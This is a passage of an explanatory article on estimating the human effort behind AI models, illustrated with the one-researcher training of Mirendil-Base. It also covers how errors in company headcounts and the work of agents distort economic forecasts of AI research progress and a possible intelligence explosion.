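5. **Estimate by a second method.** A contributor list and a company's accounts, for example, depend on different guesses. Whoever makes the second estimate should ideally not have seen the first. AcaWiki's *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, a summary of Jørgensen's overview, quotes his advice to keep estimators independent and away from misleading information.
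6. **State a range.** Jørgensen recommends setting its width from past errors. For engineer-years of AI models there is almost no such record, so a range should be wider than it feels it needs to be.

### The steps applied to Mirendil-Base

In October 2026, news spread that one researcher had trained a large AI model in three and a half months for less than $10 million. The model, Mirendil-Base, predicts computer code and has 100 billion to 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its developer, Mirendil, is an American start-up that builds tools to automate AI research.

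The claim goes back to a post on Mirendil's own website. *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), an Ifeng (凤凰网) article, repeats the three numbers under the post's title and calls the $10 million a cost. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026) reports that the money covers computing for the agents, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run. The figure therefore excludes the researcher's pay and is not the full cost of the model.

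One person for three and a half months is 3.5 person-months, or 0.29 engineer-years, if the researcher worked full time on the project.

The boundary of the count is unusually clear in some respects. According to Ifeng, the researcher and the agents started without inherited code or a ready-made training framework, though they used general libraries such as PyTorch and modeled their work on popular open-source projects. They trained only on public data, so no annotators are missing from the count. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code, while the researcher decided what to try and which results to trust.

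The October figure leaves out other work. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reports in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* that post-training was still to come. By mid-November further training had turned Mirendil-Base into Fern, a model for coding and research, and the figure can't include that labour. The count of one researcher also doesn't appear to include whoever built Lor, Mirendil's platform for running hundreds of agents at once, if the project used it, or the cloud companies' staff who keep Mirendil's computers running.

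These gaps affect the comparison that made the claim newsworthy. Ifeng contrasts the one researcher with the dozens of people such a model normally takes, or the hundreds at large companies. Many people on a large company's team work on post-training or on tools that serve several models.

Mirendil has a strong incentive to report a small number. It offers Lor to small teams that want to train their own models, and on 12 November, three weeks after the post, it announced that it had raised $1 billion. The project also set out to test whether one person could do the job, so the figure shows what the company could manage with one researcher, which may not be how many people it would normally assign.

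A second estimate can't come from accounts, because Mirendil hasn't published any. It can start from the people. MoveTheNeedle.news names four members of the team, and Kleiner Perkins' *Mirendil building the system that builds systems*, an investor's account, describes the same four. The company may well employ more. The table below adds modest help from colleagues, and all the numbers after the first row are guesses:

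| Work | Engineer-years |
|---|---|
| the researcher, full time for 3.5 months | 0.29 |
| three colleagues who each gave 10–30% of their time to advice, reviews and computer problems | 0.09–0.26 |
| two people who built agent tools for 3–6 months beforehand, with a third of their work charged to this model | 0.17–0.33 |
| Total | about 0.5–0.9 |

The third is included because Yang reports that Mirendil was training two larger versions of the model at the same time, and all three could use the same tools. If nobody helped and the tools already existed for other purposes, the company's figure of 0.29 needs no adjustment. These choices greatly affect the estimate for a small project. Three colleagues each giving 30% of their time would nearly double the human effort here, but the same help would not change the rounded figure for a project of 85 engineer-years.

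The agents' work should be counted separately, but outsiders don't know how long the agents ran or what they cost. If they cost $1 million, a tenth of the $10 million, the same money would have paid about three engineers for a year at $330,000 each, which is ten times the researcher's own effort.

A careful version of the claim is that training Mirendil-Base, before post-training, took roughly 0.3 to 0.9 engineer-years of human work, plus an unknown amount of work by AI agents. The upper end is three times the figure in circulation, but still far below what dozens of people would put in on the same job. Thirty people working full time for three and a half months would put in almost 9 engineer-years.

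## What staffing errors do to AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress treat research as a production process that turns people's work and computing power into better methods. Forecasters usually measure the output as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power. They use staff numbers to estimate how much research effort past gains took, and how much that effort would grow if AI systems did the research.

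### Labour as an input and as a baseline

Forecasters want to know how much efficiency improves when research effort grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate this return to research:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here $g_A$ is the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is that of research inputs. Both are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples in a year has a growth rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If $r$ is 2, doubling the inputs eventually quadruples efficiency. Once AI systems do all the research, progress keeps speeding up if $r$ is above 1 and nothing else holds it back, and gradually slows if $r$ is below 1.

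Inputs include computing power as well as people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar estimate for the years after ChatGPT's release. They estimated labour growth at 0.85 a year (2.3-fold) from OpenAI's staff counts and computing growth at 1.3 from its spending, and gave computing two-thirds of the weight. With efficiency growing at 1.1, $r$ is 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.96.

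Measuring research effort by the number of published papers instead of staff count gave central estimates above 1. Neither measure is good, because paper counts for one field leave out ideas borrowed from other fields, and a company's staff count leaves out the academics whose work it uses. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the 0.96 estimate.

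Forecasters also use staff numbers as a baseline for measuring growth in the research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems match human experts at AI research, one developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. If a company has 2,000 researchers, an AI workforce equal to a million would be a 500-fold increase, but a forecaster who thought the company had 4,000 would calculate a 250-fold increase.

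### Errors in level and errors in growth

That twofold overcount has no effect on $r$ if it is the same every year, because the growth rate stays the same. A change in the mix of staff does affect it:

| | Start of year | End of year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 times |
| Percentage in research | 60% | 40% | |
| Researchers | 600 | 1,200 | 2 times |
| Researchers, if every count is twice too high | 1,200 | 2,400 | 2 times |

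A forecaster who uses total headcount here would think research labour had tripled. This mistake is realistic for recent years, when Anthropic and OpenAI have been advertising more sales jobs.

The mistake matters more when labour is given more weight. Suppose efficiency also triples each year. If labour is the only input, counting researchers instead of total headcount raises $r$ from 1.0 to 1.58. If labour accounts for a third of research spending and computing power triples too, the same correction raises $r$ only from 1.0 to 1.14.

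Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They calculate that AI progress could then keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raised research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, which is too small. That estimate uses a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. With $r$ at 1.14, the threshold falls to between 13% and 14%, which is still above the estimated gain. If labour were the only input, the threshold would fall to just under 10%, and the conclusion that progress could not keep accelerating in this way would be much less secure.

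The output is even more uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth for the whole development process that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would more than double $r$. Davidson adds that some methods work better in larger training runs, so part of the measured improvement comes from having more chips. He guesses this bias is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

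### Can more labour make up for scarce computing power?

AI systems could add researchers much faster than anyone could build chips for their experiments. Progress could still accelerate if the extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but not if they mostly wait for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

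$$F = \left(\gamma\, C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is effective research effort, $C$ computing power for research, $L$ labour, and γ the weight on computing. Suppose the two have equal weight, and a company gets 100 times as much labour but no more chips:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times |
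| 1 (a limiting case of the formula) | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

When σ is below 1, scarce computing power eventually stops extra labour from helping, whereas above 1 labour can make up for the shortage. At 0.5, for example, effort could never more than double, however much labour the company added. Ho and Whitfill work through the case where σ is exactly 1. Because they give computing two-thirds of the weight, the returns to extra labour alone are a third of their original estimates, and all of these reduced returns are below 1.

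Whether AI labour can replace human labour is a separate question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) addresses it with a model but leaves shortages of computing power for experiments to later work.

### A study built on company headcounts

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should have shifted heavily towards chips:

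$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where $w$ is pay and $p$ the price of computing power. The slope of this line is the estimate of σ.

The study's data rely on a lot of guesswork. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a market-research firm, and don't separate researchers from other staff, so the study assumes that the research share stayed constant. It also sets every company's research computing at a third of its training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

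Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways. One uses the raw amount of computing power. The other assumes that larger models need larger experiments, so what matters is how many experiments near the size of the latest model a company can afford. They then repeated both with different data or methods:

| Version | σ, raw computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, 27 data points | 2.58 | −0.10 |
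| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Each data point is one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. Negative values are impossible in the model, and the main negative estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the left column mostly suggests that labour can replace computing power, and the right column suggests that it can't at all. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but one check gives 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line at 1.

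None of these checks changes the headcounts, so readers have to work out the effect of staffing errors themselves. Overcounting a company's researchers by the same proportion every year doesn't affect σ, because the calculation gives each company its own constant, but a change in the share of staff who do research does. For example, suppose pay rises tenfold relative to the price of computing. A σ of 2.58 then means that computing power per employee rises 380-fold. If the research share fell from 60% to 40% over the same period, computing power per researcher would rise 570-fold, and σ should be 2.76. This correction is small compared with the gap between the two columns.

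The right column is more exposed to headcount errors. The study sets research computing at a fixed third of training computing, so adjusting for training computing removes all variation in research computing and leaves only variation in headcount for pay and prices to explain. A falling research share could push this estimate up or down, depending on when the share fell.

Miscounting total employees also distorts average pay, which the study calculates for DeepMind and the early OpenAI by dividing staff costs by headcount. An error that varies from year to year therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which tends to pull σ towards 1.

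Better headcounts alone would not show which version is right. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, which is still unclear. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

### Extending a short series

Small differences in growth become enormous when someone projects them over many years. In 2025 a writer on an online forum extended the headcounts of several AI companies into the future, using mostly market-research figures. When Epoch AI published its own collection, based on press reports, the writer repeated the exercise with those:

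| Company and source | Yearly growth | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, mostly market research | 2.4 times | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
| Anthropic, press reports | 3 times | 14,000 | 360,000 | 9.4 million |
| OpenAI, mostly market research | 2 times | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI, press reports | 1.7 times | 7,400 | 37,000 | 180,000 |

Press figures for OpenAI's headcount in 2025 were about half the market-research figures. By 2033 the projections based on them differ tenfold, mostly because the growth rates differ. For Anthropic, the press figures started lower but lead to a projection four times higher. That projection, 9.4 million people, is more than the 6.4 million who worked in the whole American technology industry.

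The writer described the exercise as extrapolating "recklessly" and didn't present these as serious predictions. If the original trend continued to 2047, Anthropic would have 600 billion employees, which the writer called ridiculous. Some sources gave only a year or a month, and the choice of exact date could change a growth rate by 0.4, for example from 2.4 to 2.0.

Extrapolating the two Anthropic trends worked well over one year. They imply about 5,700 and 6,100 employees at the end of September 2026, and the company had 5,300. Errors come from assuming that a young company's growth rate will last. In 2023 Anthropic more than tripled its staff by adding 215 people. To grow at that rate from 5,300, it would have to add about 13,400 in a year.

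Forecasters can allow for this by assuming that growth slows over time. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, does so for both human labour and computing power.

### How agents break the series

Whitfill and Wu could treat labour and people as the same thing because they assumed AI did no research work before 2025. The same assumption would not hold today. At OpenAI, agents' total running time overtook the staff's working time in the summer of 2026.

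Suppose a company goes from 600 researchers to 1,200, while its agents go from doing almost nothing to doing a tenth as much work as the people. Its research labour has grown 2.2-fold. If the agents instead end up doing as much work as the people, it has grown fourfold. The headcount is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from it which growth rate to use.

Agents are also difficult to measure by spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of research computing going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but they found no data on how much of total research spending this represents. If agents averaged 5% of spending over a period of hundredfold growth, they would add 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.23 to the growth of inputs. Tripling the number of human researchers, at a third of spending, would add 0.37. Cunningham and colleagues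 leave agents out of their main calculation, partly because the efficiency growth they use dates from 2024. Omitting agents is reasonable for that period, but it won't work for estimates based on 2026 data.

Forecasters can't rely on a falling headcount to reveal automation either. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect human work to become more valuable as long as people still have to do some of the research, such as setting its direction. Companies may therefore keep hiring researchers until they can automate nearly all of the work.

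### What forecasters want companies to publish

Chan, Padarath and colleagues ask for the number of AI researchers by team and seniority, excluding business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. They note that HR departments already keep most of these records. They also want to know how researchers divide their time. Companies could measure this with tracking software if they can settle the privacy concerns.

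Cunningham and colleagues want research spending broken down into people, computing for experiments and computing for AI agents. To learn how well labour can substitute for computing power, companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but they make such trade-offs in their work.

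Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report the spending split to the government and to outside auditors. OpenAI supports requiring companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself. To fix the error in the staffing table above, companies would only need to disclose the percentage of their employees who work in research, counted the same way every year.
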